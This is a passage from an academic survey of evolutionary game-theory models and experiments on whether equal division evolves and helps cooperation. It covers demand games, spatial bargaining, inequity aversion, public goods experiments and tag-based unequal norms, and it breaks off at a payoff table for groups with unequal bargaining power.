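Skyrms got much stronger results by dropping the assumption that players meet at random. In his model, if a share p of the population makes some demand, a player who makes it meets another of the same kind with probability p + e(1 − p), where e measures the correlation. Encounters are random when e is 0, and players meet only their own kind when e is 1. With demands of a third, a half and two-thirds, the unequal mixture practically disappeared at e = 0.2, and populations that started with all three demands ended up demanding half.

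The game with demands of 3, 5 and 7 shows why. With e = 0.2, players who demand 7 meet each other more often and do worse, so the mixture shifts until about 54% of players demand 3. A rare player who demands 5 now meets another such player 20% of the time and a player who demands 3 about 43% of the time, for an average payoff of 5 × 0.63, or about 3.14. The other players average 3, so equal division can spread even when very few players start with it.

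D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, object that Skyrms gives little reason to expect this kind of correlation. If children learn their strategies from their parents and mostly deal with people who grew up around them, they will tend to meet others who use the same strategy. But Skyrms also wanted the model to cover rational deliberators who choose whatever strategy has been doing best. A rational player surrounded by people who ask for little would do better to ask for a lot than to copy them.

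Once players can influence whom they meet, the partners they want depend on how much they demand. Players who demand half want to meet one another, those who demand a third do equally well with any partner, and those who demand two-thirds want to avoid one another. If players who demand half can recognise one another, those who demand two-thirds presumably can too.

D'Arms and colleagues simulated these possibilities in a finite population. When only the players who demanded half sought out their own kind, with a correlation of 0.2, the unequal mixture became stable again. The same happens with demands of 3, 5 and 7. Players who demand 7 no longer meet each other more often than chance, so the mixture returns to 3/7 demanding 3 and 4/7 demanding 7, and a rare player who demands 5 earns only 2.71 on average. When D'Arms and colleagues also let greedy players avoid one another to the same degree,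 the basin of the unequal mixture grew by roughly 67%. Lowering the payoffs of players who were choosy about partners enlarged it by about another 13%, since the modest players, who accept anyone, lost nothing.

Equal division remains a stable outcome in all of these versions. The objection is to treating it as nearly inevitable.

### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms found a way for correlation to arise without being assumed. They placed 10,000 players on a 100-by-100 grid. In each generation, every player divides ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours and adds up its winnings. It then copies the demand of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour won more than it did.

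Equal division took over the whole grid in more than 99.5% of runs that began from random starting points. In each of the exceptions, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players had demanded 5 at the start. The process took about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under replicator dynamics. In another experiment, Alexander and Skyrms left out demands of 5 at first, and the grid settled into a cycle between patterns of 4 and 6. When they let players occasionally try random demands, the first small cluster of players demanding 5 grew until it had replaced everyone else.

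The grid model differs from replicator dynamics both in who meets whom and in how players imitate, so Alexander and Skyrms varied these separately, with 10,000 runs of each combination. With fixed neighbours, equal division won 9,972 times when players copied their best neighbour, and 9,973 times when they copied a more successful neighbour with a probability that depended on that neighbour's success. With neighbours drawn at random in every generation, it won 6,833 and 6,964 times respectively. So equal division wins more often on the grid than under replicator dynamics because neighbours are fixed.

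A player who demands 5 and is surrounded by others who do the same earns 40 from eight games. Suppose the territory next to this cluster contains a mixture of players who demand 4 and players who demand 6. A player on the border who demands 6 gets nothing from its three neighbours in the cluster and has at best five neighbours who demand 4, so it earns at most 30. The cluster players facing it earn 35. The players outside therefore copy those inside, and the cluster grows. A more extreme strategy can spread temporarily. A border player who demands 9 can earn 45 from five neighbours who demand 1, and everyone around it copies it. But the new players demanding 9 are then next to one another and earn very little. Within two generations, the cluster has recovered the territory it lost and expanded further.

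*Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* (Alexander 2000) replies to D'Arms and colleagues. It sketches an account of evolutionary explanation meant to avoid their methodological criticisms, and develops a spatial model that reaches equal division more reliably than either their model or Skyrms's. The spatial approach explains well where correlation comes from, since agents who copy their neighbours form clusters even if they don't intend to.

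The grid model does less to answer the point about choosing partners, because its players cannot move. A player who demands 7 and has run out of modest neighbours cannot look for new ones, whereas players in the model by D'Arms and colleagues can. Alexander and Skyrms suggest that bargaining with neighbours may be closer to the early phases of human cultural evolution than bargaining with strangers. That seems plausible for people who lived in small bands, but bargaining with neighbours is a much less plausible model for agents that can deal with anyone and drop a partner freely.

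### Refusing low offers

In the ultimatum game, selection seems to favour the same lopsided split as self-interest. If nobody hears about refusals, responders who accept anything earn the most, and proposers can offer the minimum.

Information about past play can reverse this. In a model by Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund, which Torsell describes in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (2026), proposers can find out how responders have behaved before. Responders who refuse small offers get a reputation for it, and proposers offer them more than they offer responders who have accepted such offers. Suppose a responder turns down 1 unit today and the next proposer, hearing of this, offers 5 instead of 1. The responder has lost 1 unit and gained 4, so a refusal that would look like spite in a single game has left it better off over two.

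But reputation alone doesn't explain why offers settle at half. A proposer facing a responder known to refuse anything below 8 would still do better to offer 8 and keep 2 than to be refused and get nothing. Something else must stop responders from holding out for more than an equal share.

Past refusals can also matter when the same partners play repeatedly. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) allows only two offers, an equal one and a very low one, which in its simulations are 5 and 0.5 when scaled to ten units. In each round, the offerer makes an offer and the accepter demands one of these amounts at the same time. A low offer fails if the demand is high. Offerers and accepters belong to separate populations, and each player can respond to what its partner did in the previous round. When the game is played only once,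 low offers and low demands are stable, but equal division is not.

Repetition can make fair play stable too. Players who comply start high and then match their partner's last move. Two compliers split equally in every round, so the offerer averages 5. An offerer who always offers 0.5 to a complying accepter gets nothing in the first round, because the accepter starts with a high demand, but gets 9.5 in every later round. If another round follows with probability δ, this offerer averages 9.5δ over the expected length of the game. Complying is therefore better for the offerer when δ is below 5/9.5, or about 0.53, which corresponds to a game of about two rounds on average, but in longer games the gains from low offers outweigh the first-round loss.

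This reverses the usual finding for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation needs a long future. In longer games, fair division needs tough accepters, who demand 5 every time whatever they were offered, so that a greedy offerer never earns anything. Complying offerers paired with tough accepters can resist invasion by purely unfair players however long the game lasts.

But while all offers are high, compliant accepters do as well as tough ones, so selection doesn't keep accepters tough. If enough of them become compliant, greedy offerers can profit again in long games. Accordingly, when Mandal and colleagues simulated wholly unfair populations with random mutations, fair pairs came to predominate at δ = 0.3, but unfair states became more common at δ = 0.9. Fairness also declined as the populations grew.

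The model also assumes that the only alternative to a very low offer is an equal split. If the high offer were 4 instead of 5, the same calculation would raise the critical value of δ to about 0.63, so compliers could sustain that offer in longer games than they could an equal one. Mandal and colleagues show how a generous offer can survive among players who respond to each other, but a somewhat unequal offer would survive more easily than an equal one.

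### Does a dislike of inequality pay?

In the models so far, agents evolve a habit of demanding or offering some amount, and it is unclear how much that habit has to do with morality. Critics complain that the simulations fail to specify what they are supposed to explain. Volkov replies in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* that the models can explain moral emotions, if we understand emotions by their function. Another response is to let preferences evolve instead of fixed demands.

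Torsell does this with two types of player. Selfish players care only about how many units they receive. Inequity-averse players also dislike a difference between their own share and their partner's. If player i receives πᵢ units and its partner receives πⱼ, an averse player's utility is

uᵢ = πᵢ − α|πᵢ − πⱼ|

where α is a positive number that measures how strongly the player dislikes inequality. Say that the players may demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and that α is 0.25. If one gets 7.5 and the other 2.5, the difference of 5 units lowers each averse player's utility by 1.25. The outcome is then worth 6.25 to an averse player who came out ahead and 1.25 to one who came out behind. An equal split is worth 5, as it is to a selfish player.

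In the indirect evolutionary approach, players choose according to their utility, but their material payoffs determine how common each type is in the next generation. Disliking inequality does not itself raise a player's material payoff, so inequality-averse players can spread only if they earn more than selfish ones.

Each player plays all 50 rounds of its life with one randomly drawn partner and learns by a rule called fictitious play. It starts with random expectations about what the partner will demand. After each round it gives a little more weight to the demand it just saw, and always chooses the demand with the highest expected utility given those weights. It does not know its partner's type, or even whether its partner is rational. Once a pair reaches an equilibrium, it stays there for the remaining rounds. Torsell simulated all three kinds of pair and got the following averages for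 α = 0.25.

| Pair | Runs that end in an equal split | Rounds before settling | Total units received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | 82% | 6.1 | 228 each |
| One selfish, one averse | 90% | 4.9 | Selfish 223, averse 236 |
| Two averse players | 95% | 2.8 | 234 each |

An averse player does better than a selfish one with either type of partner. It gets 236 instead of 228 with a selfish partner, and 234 instead of 223 with an averse one. The averse type must therefore take over completely under any dynamics in which types with higher average payoffs grow faster, provided some players are averse at the start. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 players, in which chance plays a part. Averse players took over in 990 of them, and in the other ten nearly everyone had been selfish at the start.

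Inequality-averse people get more than people who care only about their own share, mainly because they are less willing to back down. Suppose a player expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player will ask for only 2.5 once it thinks the chance of a 7.5 demand is above one half. For an averse player, the threshold is 5/7, because getting 2.5 while the partner gets 7.5 is worth less to it. An averse player is also slightly less inclined to demand 7.5, but this difference is much smaller. So when a mixed pair ends up at an unequal split, the averse player usually has the larger share. This happened in 7.2% of runs, while the selfish player got the larger share in 2.1%.

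The other reason is learning speed. Until a pair settles on a division, some of its demands clash or leave units unclaimed, and that waste counts against both players. For an averse player, 5 is the best demand under most expectations about what the other will demand, so two averse players quickly reach the equal split. Two selfish players are more sensitive to their first guesses and take about three rounds longer to settle.

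Neither effect would appear in a model without learning. At α = 0.25 all three kinds of pair have the same equilibria, so analyzing the equilibria alone gives no reason to expect either type to do better. The speed advantage should matter less over longer lives, since three wasted rounds are a smaller part of 500 rounds than of 50, but the advantage in unequal splits should remain.

The result holds for stronger degrees of inequity aversion, for players who value each additional unit less than the last, and for most other sets of demands. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, averse players receive 243 from selfish partners and 240 from averse ones, while selfish players receive 234 and 230. The advantage almost vanishes with demands of 4, 5 and 6, where every type gets about 222 from every partner, except that two averse players get 223 each.

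Torsell stresses that the model includes only two types and one game, and that inequity aversion could be a handicap in other games. The choice of types seems especially important, because averse players benefit mostly from their reluctance to accept less than their partner and little from their dislike of having more. A third type that minded inequality only when it was behind might do as well or better. Smith and colleagues found roughly this pattern among the Hadza, and it is less egalitarian than the attitude in Torsell's formula.

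Jeong-Yoo Kim and K. M. Lee reached a less encouraging result in 2023. According to Torsell, they also had selfish and inequity-averse players compete in a version of the demand game, but their players did not know how much there was to divide and could make alternating offers. Inequity aversion evolved when players knew their partner's type, but this result did not hold when they were uncertain about it.

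Torsell's players don't know their partner's type either, yet inequity aversion still evolves among them. The games differ in several ways, so the two results need not conflict. One likely reason for the difference is that Torsell's players have 50 rounds to learn how their partner behaves. A selfish player who repeatedly faces demands of 5 learns to demand 5 as well, without knowing why its partner insists on that amount. If partners met only once and could not recognise each other's type, refusing less than half would lose the averse player some deals and never improve its partner's behaviour. Similarly, refusing low offers in Nowak, Page and Sigmund's model benefits players only because later proposers hear about it. Refusing to accept less than half seems to benefit an agent when others can discover this in time to adjust.

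### Symmetric roles and similar power

The models of the demand game draw all their players from a single population, in which nobody can tell who is supposed to ask for more. Inequality is so wasteful for this reason. In the mixture of 3 and 7, just over half of all meetings end in a clash or leave units unclaimed. If the players could use some visible mark to decide who demands 7 and who demands 3, they would waste nothing and average 5, as they do under equal division, so equal division would have no advantage in efficiency.

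Fixed roles also matter. Mandal and colleagues model offerers and accepters as separate populations. When these populations are very large, the state in which all offers and demands are low remains stable against every fair combination they tested, however long the game lasts. An offerer never becomes an accepter, so it has nothing to gain from a rule that protects accepters.

Finally, the players in all these models are about equally powerful. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, and neither can punish the other or leave for a better option. Suppose instead that some players can secure 4 units alone, as A could in the bargaining example. If partners demand either 3 or 5, a player with nothing to fall back on does better by demanding 7 than 5 only when more than 5/7 of partners demand 3. For a player with 4 units to fall back on, the threshold is only 1/3. Imitation would then no longer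 lead everyone towards the same demand, because a strategy that works for the strong could leave the weak worse off.

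## Does treating members as equals help a group cooperate?

In models of the demand game, the players are given the ten units and only have to divide them. A population can therefore evolve towards equal division without equality having helped anyone to cooperate. *Natural Social Contracts* (Skyrms 2013) treats cooperating to produce a surplus and deciding how to divide it as separate problems. A norm for dividing the surplus may do nothing to help a group produce it.

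To show that equality causes cooperation, we would have to compare groups that differ in how equally they treat their members but are otherwise alike. A correlation between equal sharing and cooperation isn't enough, because groups that already cooperate well may find equal sharing easier to keep up. If equality does cause cooperation, the case for convergence is stronger, because any group that wanted the benefits of cooperation would have a reason to adopt equality, whatever its history.

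### How equality could help

Treating members as equals could reduce the number of failed bargains. In the demand game, though, players would avoid clashes just as well if they used a visible mark to decide who asks for more.

People may also be more willing to join a venture if they expect a fair share of the proceeds. Suppose A and B can produce 12 units together or 5 each alone. B will work alone if it expects 4 units from working with A, and will join A if it expects 6. But B would also join for 5.5, because it only needs more than it could produce alone. An equal split doesn't always provide that. If A could produce 7 units alone and B only 1, they would still gain 4 by working together, but A would refuse an equal split because it would get only 6.

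An equal split might also reduce fighting and guarding. Suppose two parties divide ten units, and either can start a fight in which each has an even chance of winning all ten and each uses up 1 unit. Each would then end a fight with 4 units on average. If the split is 7 and 3, the party with 3 does better by fighting, so the party with 7 has to hire guards or risk being attacked. If each has 5, neither has a reason to attack, but the same is true of a split of 6 and 4. And if one party would win four fights out of five, it would end a fight with 7 units on average, so it would attack even if the split were equal.

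Finally, an equal split is a focal point, an option that people choose when they must match one another without communicating, because it stands out. Two people who must name the same division of ten units will probably both say 5 and 5. This helps only if it is obvious what equality requires, which it may not be when people differ in resources or abilities.

### Cooperating first and bargaining afterwards

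Wagner (2012), in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, modeled production and division together. Players first choose whether to hunt stag or hare. A player who hunts hare gets the same amount whatever the other player does, while a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If both hunt stag, they produce a surplus and play the demand game over it, each demanding a third, a half or two-thirds.

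Suppose the surplus is 12 units, so the possible demands are 4, 6 and 8. When the players only have to divide it, replicator dynamics lead to equal division from 71.7% of starting points. The rest lead to a mixture in which half the players demand 4 and half demand 8. Everyone in the mixture earns 4 on average, because demands of 8 fail half the time.

If hunting hare pays 5, hare hunters do better than anyone in the mixture, so the mixture does not last. Equal division pays 6, so it survives. In general, if a player can get between a third and half of the surplus alone, cooperation in this model lasts only when the hunters share equally. When hunting hare pays less than a third of the surplus, the mixture is stable. But for every payoff Wagner tried, equal division was still more common among populations that ended up cooperating than in the demand game alone.

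Wagner also compared the combined game with an ordinary stag hunt, in which successful hunters automatically get half each. When hunting hare yielded little, more starting points led to cooperation in the combined game, where players had to bargain over their shares. This comparison doesn't support the claim that fairness promotes cooperation, because the ordinary stag hunt already guarantees equal shares.

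The way the model counts strategies probably explains part of this. In the combined game, three of the four strategies begin by hunting stag, compared with one of two in the ordinary stag hunt. When Wagner added three versions of hare hunting, one for each demand, cooperation still had an advantage, but over a narrower range of payoffs.

The collapse of the unequal mixture is better evidence for a causal link, since there an unequal division does destroy cooperation. But this result depends on how unequal the division is. If the players could demand 5.5 or 6.5 instead of 4 or 8, a mixture of those demands would pay 5.5 on average, and players would have no reason to hunt hare for 5 instead.

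### When members have different resources and abilities

In public goods games, researchers can vary what members have while keeping the rest of the game the same. For *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues recruited 436 people online to play in pairs for at least 20 rounds. In each round, both players received an endowment and chose how much of it to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divided the result equally between the two players. Productivity was either 1.6 for both players, or 1.9 for one and 1.3 for the other. In the treatments with unequal endowments, one player received three times as much as the other.

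A player with productivity 1.3 loses 0.35 units on every unit contributed, since only half of the 1.3 comes back. A player with productivity 1.9 loses just 0.05. Full cooperation can last only if the threat of losing the partner's future contributions outweighs what a player saves by withholding now. If another round follows with probability δ, this requires

δrⱼeⱼ/2 ≥ (1 − rᵢ/2)eᵢ

for each player i with partner j, where e stands for endowment and r for productivity. Applying this condition to a pair with 48 units per round gives the following results.

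| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Surplus if both contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 24 and 24 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 28.8 |
| Unequal endowments | 36 and 12 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 28.8 |
| Unequal productivity | 24 and 24 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 28.8 |
| Aligned inequality | 36 and 12 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 36.0 |
| Misaligned inequality | 12 and 36 | 1.9 and 1.3 | Not possible | 21.6 |

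When both players are equally productive, unequal endowments make cooperation harder to sustain. When one is more productive, giving that player more makes cooperation easier to sustain and more valuable. The less productive player is more tempted to withhold, and a smaller endowment leaves that player with less to withhold and more to lose. In this case, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player has about 2.2 times as much as the other. Hauser and colleagues also proved that full cooperation becomes impossible once one player has nearly everything.

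The experimental results matched these predictions. Aligned inequality produced the largest surplus of the five treatments, and people contributed much less under misaligned inequality. Most richer players who were also more productive contributed the same fraction of their endowment as their partner, while those who were less productive often gave only as many units as their partner did.

So some inequality in what people bring to a venture can raise cooperation, but the rules here still divided the product equally. If both players contribute everything under aligned inequality, each ends the round with 42 units, although one started with 36 and the other with 12. The experiment supports giving more resources to those who can use them better, but it doesn't test whether giving them a larger share of the proceeds would help.

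*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) repeated and extended this work with more than 1,600 in-person participants. Pairs contributed about 70% of their endowments under full equality, unequal productivity and aligned inequality, but about 55% under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus, in both pairs and groups of four.

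The benefit of unequal endowments disappeared in a second type of game, where each player received 20 units if the pair's contributions reached a threshold, and nothing from the public good otherwise. Inequality lowered total payoffs in this game even when the richer player was more productive. Pairs reached the threshold most often when their endowments were equal.

Wang and colleagues suggest that unequal players may disagree about which way of reaching the threshold is fair. For example, suppose both players have productivity 1.6 and so must contribute 24 units between them. If each starts with 24, contributing 12 each means equal amounts, equal fractions and equal final payoffs. If one starts with 36 and the other with 12, no split achieves all three, since equal amounts would be 12 each but equal fractions would be 18 and 6.

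| Rule | Richer player gives | Poorer player gives | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 12 | 12 | 44 and 20 |
| Equal fractions | 18 | 6 | 38 and 26 |
| Equal final payoffs | 24 | 0 | 32 and 32 |

The richer player has a selfish reason to favour contributing equal amounts, while the poorer player has one to favour contributing equal fractions of their endowments. Equal payoffs would leave the richer player with less than the 36 units it could keep by contributing nothing. Players with equal endowments have one focal point, but players with unequal endowments have at least two, both of which could be called egalitarian.

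*Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* reviews older experiments with unequal endowments and reports mixed results, though several found lower contributions in unequal groups. Most experiments compare equality with only one level of inequality, so Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, used a meta-analysis to study how much the size of the inequality matters. The pooled data suggest that cooperation falls as inequality grows, though each further increase has a smaller effect, and that the effect is much weaker when players can punish one another. Xu (2023), in *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital*, points out that inequality in the laboratory is modest compared with real differences in income and wealth, so its effects outside the laboratory may be larger.

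### When people can see who is rich

Inequality of wealth might affect cooperation less than people's awareness of it does. Nishi, Shirado and colleagues, in *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks* (2015), placed 1,462 people in 80 networks of about 17 players, each connected to around five neighbours at first. In each of ten rounds, players could either pay 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100, or give nothing. They could sometimes make or break connections. Players started with an average of 500 units in every condition, but the Gini coefficient of their starting wealth, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was 0, 0.2 or 0.4. In some networks, players could see their neighbours' wealth.

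Initial inequality had no statistically significant effect on how often people cooperated, although more unequal networks accumulated less wealth. Visibility, by contrast, lowered the rate of cooperation by about 21 percentage points and left players with about one fewer connection on average.

Where initial inequality was high and wealth was visible, players who were richer than their neighbours cooperated less than poorer ones, so they gained from their neighbours' contributions and stayed ahead. Where everyone had started equal, players who became richer than their neighbours cooperated more, which gave the others a chance to catch up. Gächter (2015), in *Visible inequality breeds more inequality*, describes a process in which people who see inequality cooperate less, which makes it worse. That fits the networks that started unequal, but Nishi and colleagues found that visibility also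 reduced cooperation in networks that started equal.

Seeing one another's wealth may make people treat the game as a competition. If so, a norm of equal shares might have a drawback, because people have to keep track of who has what to enforce it. A norm of equal standing would not need such close tracking. The experiment tested neither norm, however. It also cannot show whether equality reduces conflict, because the players could not steal from one another or pay for guards.

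### Equal offers in games that are hard to solve

Equality might also help people reach agreement when they can't work out how strong their positions are. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, tested this with students at Caltech and UC Irvine. Three players divided a prize by majority vote, so the proposer needed only one other vote. If every proposal failed, the players received fixed default payoffs.

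In the one-round game, the defaults were 5% of the prize for the proposer, 5% for a second player and 90% for the third. The proposer's best plan was obviously to offer the second player slightly more than 5% and keep the rest.

The two-round game used the same defaults, but if the first proposal failed, the other player with a low default would make a second one. The player with the 90% default looked strong but was weak, because the new proposer could win the first proposer's vote by offering about 5% and leave the 90% player with nothing. The 90% player should therefore have accepted almost any offer in the first round. The three-round game set all defaults to zero and required players to think one step further ahead. When players knew each proposer one round in advance, the first proposer could again, in theory, take practically everything.

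The results below come from the later matches, after the students had practised. For three rounds, the results cover games in which someone else would make the second proposal.

| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech: equal offers, as a share of all first offers | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Caltech: equal offers, as a share of offers to one weak partner | 9% | 7% | 62% |
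| UCI: equal offers, as a share of all first offers | 14% | 51% | 83% |
| UCI: equal offers, as a share of offers to one weak partner | 12% | About a third | About 90% |

At UCI, the last figure was about 84% when the first proposer was also due to make the second proposal.

These offers were equal only among the players they included, and they often excluded someone. An equal offer to one weak partner gave those two players half each and the third nothing. At Caltech, 37% of the first offers that passed in three-round games were splits of this kind, and 15% gave all three players equal shares. At UCI, the figures were about 42% and 39%.

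Agranov and colleagues explain the equal offers partly by the proposer's uncertainty. Suppose a proposer thinks the smallest share a partner will accept is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some level of at least a half. The chance that the partner accepts an offer of x is then proportional to x. If the proposer expects to receive d should the offer fail, the best offer maximises (1 − x − d)x, which gives x = (1 − d)/2. A proposer who expects nothing after a failure should therefore offer half, and one who expects 20% should offer 40%. So a proposer can arrive at an equal or nearly equal offer without caring about fairness.

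The way people voted also gave proposers a reason to share more in longer games. In one-round games, the inequality of a proposal had no detectable effect on votes once voters' own shares were taken into account, but in three-round games people were significantly less likely to support unequal proposals. Given how people voted, proposers at Caltech would have earned the most by keeping 76% of the prize in one-round games, 69% in two-round games and 53% in three-round games. At UCI the figures were 73%, 59% and 51%.

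Equality seems to have been partly a shortcut for people who could not compute the game. When the students could see who was weak, most of them exploited the weakness. In one-round games, Caltech proposers who made an offer to a weak partner tried to keep 77% on average. Caltech students have higher mathematics scores than UCI students, and they moved towards equality more slowly as the games became harder. A much stronger reasoner might find the three-round game as easy as the students found the one-round game, and might then stop making equal offers.

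However, a brilliant proposer facing the UCI voters in a three-round game would still have done best by keeping only 51%, because the voters would have rejected much smaller shares. An agent would gain by dropping equality only among agents who could all work out their positions and expected one another to have done so. Stronger reasoners might also face harder games, especially if they have to predict agents as capable as themselves. Adding rounds doesn't always make people more egalitarian. In an earlier experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, which Agranov and colleagues discuss, outcomes were less equal in a two-round game between two people than in a one-round game.

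### Hierarchy as a way to coordinate

Hierarchy is a serious alternative to equality as a way to help a group cooperate. If ten people settle everything in pairs, there are 45 pairs to keep in agreement. With a thousand people, there are 499,500. If everyone in the larger group except one person at the top reports to a single superior, 999 links are enough. Someone with authority can also choose between equally good plans when there is no time to discuss them, as a ship's captain does in a storm. In the threshold game, a leader could tell the richer player to give 18 and the poorer one to give 6, and the players wouldn't need to agree on what fairness requires.

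History gives this argument some support. Large armies, states and companies nearly always have a chain of command, whereas the societies best known for equality are mostly small. Hierarchy may have spread because it helped everyone to coordinate, but it could also have spread because hierarchical groups conquered others, or because leaders became too powerful to remove. The San who settled in one place acquired leaders under conditions that would help a bully gain power at least as much as an organiser.

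An egalitarian can accept that large groups need coordinators and still deny that coordinators need higher status or a larger share. Suppose a hundred people produce 10 units each without a coordinator and 15 each when one of them coordinates. If the coordinator takes 300 of the 1,500 units, the others get about 12 each, which is more than before, so they may well accept this. But if the coordinator would have done the job for 15 units, the other 285 reflect bargaining power and contribute nothing to coordination.

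Members can give and take orders and still have equal standing, as long as the same rules bind everyone and the members can replace whoever gives the orders. This resembles the levelling Boehm describes. But removing a leader requires coordination, which becomes harder as the group grows. The members of a small camp can agree over an evening to ignore a man who gives too many orders, but a thousand people who take their instructions from him may have no way to organise without him.

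## When do unequal norms form and last?

Some hierarchies have no leader whom the others could remove. Nobody is in charge of the custom that the eldest son inherits, for example, or that women accept lower pay than men for the same work. Such customs consist of many separate dealings that people expect to go a certain way.

The models in which equal division usually evolves leave out these customs because their players cannot tell one another apart. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) argues that this is why the models look so unlike history. She draws on Carole Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* (1988), which argued that social contract theory ignores how far patriarchy shapes the rules for dividing resources, and on Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997), which made a similar case about race. To address this, O'Connor adds social categories to the models,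 so that players can recognise which group others belong to and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

### What a visible tag changes

Suppose half of a population is blue and half is red, and colour makes no difference to what anyone wants or can do. Everyone plays the demand game, in which a player can demand 3, 5 or 7, but each player now has one demand for partners of its own colour and one for partners of the other colour. Players learn only from others of their own colour.

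Nothing has changed within each colour, so players of the same colour will often settle on 5 and 5. Play between the colours has three stable outcomes: both sides demand 5, blues demand 7 and reds 3, or blues demand 3 and reds 7. Any of these can coexist with equal terms inside each group.

If the norm favours blues and people meet at random, a red gets 5 from other reds and 3 from blues, for an average of 4. A red who insists on 5 from blues gets nothing from them, and its average falls to 2.5. A blue who asks reds for 5 instead of 7 loses 2 units each time. So no individual, red or blue, gains by departing from the norm alone.

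The norm also leaves nothing wasted, because colour settles who asks for more. Tags can also help when two people have to do different jobs, since a rule such as "blues do this one, reds do that one" stops them both turning up for the same job. But if one job is better, the same rule keeps one group behind. O'Connor has used models of this kind to explain how gender categories might first have spread.

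Unequal norms can also form among agents of equal merit. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) models a hiring market in which the agents are fully symmetric, including in their initial bargaining power, and finds that discrimination can still arise at equilibrium.

### How an unequal norm could start

An unequal norm could be very unlikely to form even if it would last once it did. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) studied how one might form among people who start without any norm. Each agent remembers what its last few partners demanded, assumes the next partner will make each demand with a probability equal to its frequency in memory, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability, it picks a demand at random instead. In the version with tags, agents keep a separate memory for each tag.

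Their sample runs with tags had 50 agents of each type. Each agent had a memory of 20 encounters and a 20% chance of choosing at random. The runs started from different states and came close to the following patterns.

| Periods elapsed | Within the groups | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal division in both | Equal division |
| 150 | Equal division in one, no settled norm in the other | Equal division |
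| 225 | Equal division in both | One group gets 7, the other 3 |
| 260 | Equal division in the dominant group, no settled norm in the other | One group gets 7, the other 3 |

In the last of these runs, members of the weaker group gave way to the dominant group and also kept clashing with one another. Every agent chose what looked like its best reply.

Axtell and colleagues present these runs as illustrations and do not report how often each outcome appears. A replication by Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues, *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, suggests that the unequal outcomes are rare under these rules. When they used the same settings of 100 agents and a memory of 20, an unequal norm between the groups never emerged. It did emerge, with low probability, when they cut the population to 20 and the memory to 5.

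It appeared much more often when agents followed a simpler rule of responding only to the most frequent demand in their memory. Suppose an agent remembers eight demands of 3, six of 5 and six of 7. Under the original rule, it expects 3 units from demanding 3, 3.5 from demanding 5 and 2.8 from demanding 7, so it demands 5. Under the simpler rule, it assumes that its partner will demand 3, so it demands 7. Agents that consider everything they remember are more inclined to compromise.

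Starting conditions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. If agents' memories start out random, each demand makes up about a third of them, and 5 is clearly the best reply. In at least one run without tags, Axtell and colleagues started near the point where all three demands look equally good, so small random differences could decide the outcome.

In *Persistence of discrimination*, Weisbuch (2017) also changed the learning rule, so that agents keep a running score of what each demand has earned them and favour the demands with higher scores. The groups reached an unequal norm only if their starting scores already favoured it, so he concluded that the model explains how existing discrimination is reinforced and lasts, but not how classes emerge.

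There is strong evidence that meaningless tags can sustain inequality, but weaker evidence that they create it from nothing. Real groups, however, seldom start from nothing. A conquest, or a generation in which one group happened to own the land, would supply the initial bias that Weisbuch's agents need.

### Unequal norms among neighbours

Equal division almost always takes over when players on a grid copy their most successful neighbour, but it does less well when they rely on their own experience.

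Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011), in *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, placed 50 agents of each tag at random on a 10-by-10 grid. Agents bargained only with their eight neighbours and used the simpler memory rule. By the end of 81% of 10,000 runs, dealings within and between the groups had settled into patterns already known from the model without a grid, some equal and some unequal. Many of the other runs contained clusters with different norms. Agents on the border between two clusters kept changing their demands, which stopped each cluster's norm from spreading into the other.

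*Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* (Weisbuch 2018) shows that inequality can appear on a grid even without tags. When each player has four neighbours, players who demand 7 and players who demand 3 can form a stable chessboard pattern. Each player who demands 7 is surrounded by players who demand 3, so it always gets 7. Its location determines its share, as a tag otherwise might. The pattern lasts because players know only what their own demands have earned, and a player surrounded by demands of 7 has never earned anything by asking for more than 3. If players could copy their most successful neighbour, those getting 3 would switch to 7 and destroy the pattern.

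The unequal pattern survives only if the lower share is large enough. When each player had four neighbours, players abandoned the low demand once it was worth less than roughly 2.5 to 3 units out of ten. The high demand then lost its advantage, and equal division returned. Very unequal divisions may therefore be less stable than moderately unequal ones.

### When one group has more power

So far the two groups have had equally little to fall back on. In the next example, blues have a disagreement payoff of 4, while reds still get 0 if bargaining fails. Blues might own land, or have savings to live on during a dispute. The blue player's payoff comes first.

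| | Red demands 3 | Red demands 5 | Red demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue demands 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Blue demands 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 4, 0 |
| Blue demands 7 | 7, 3 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

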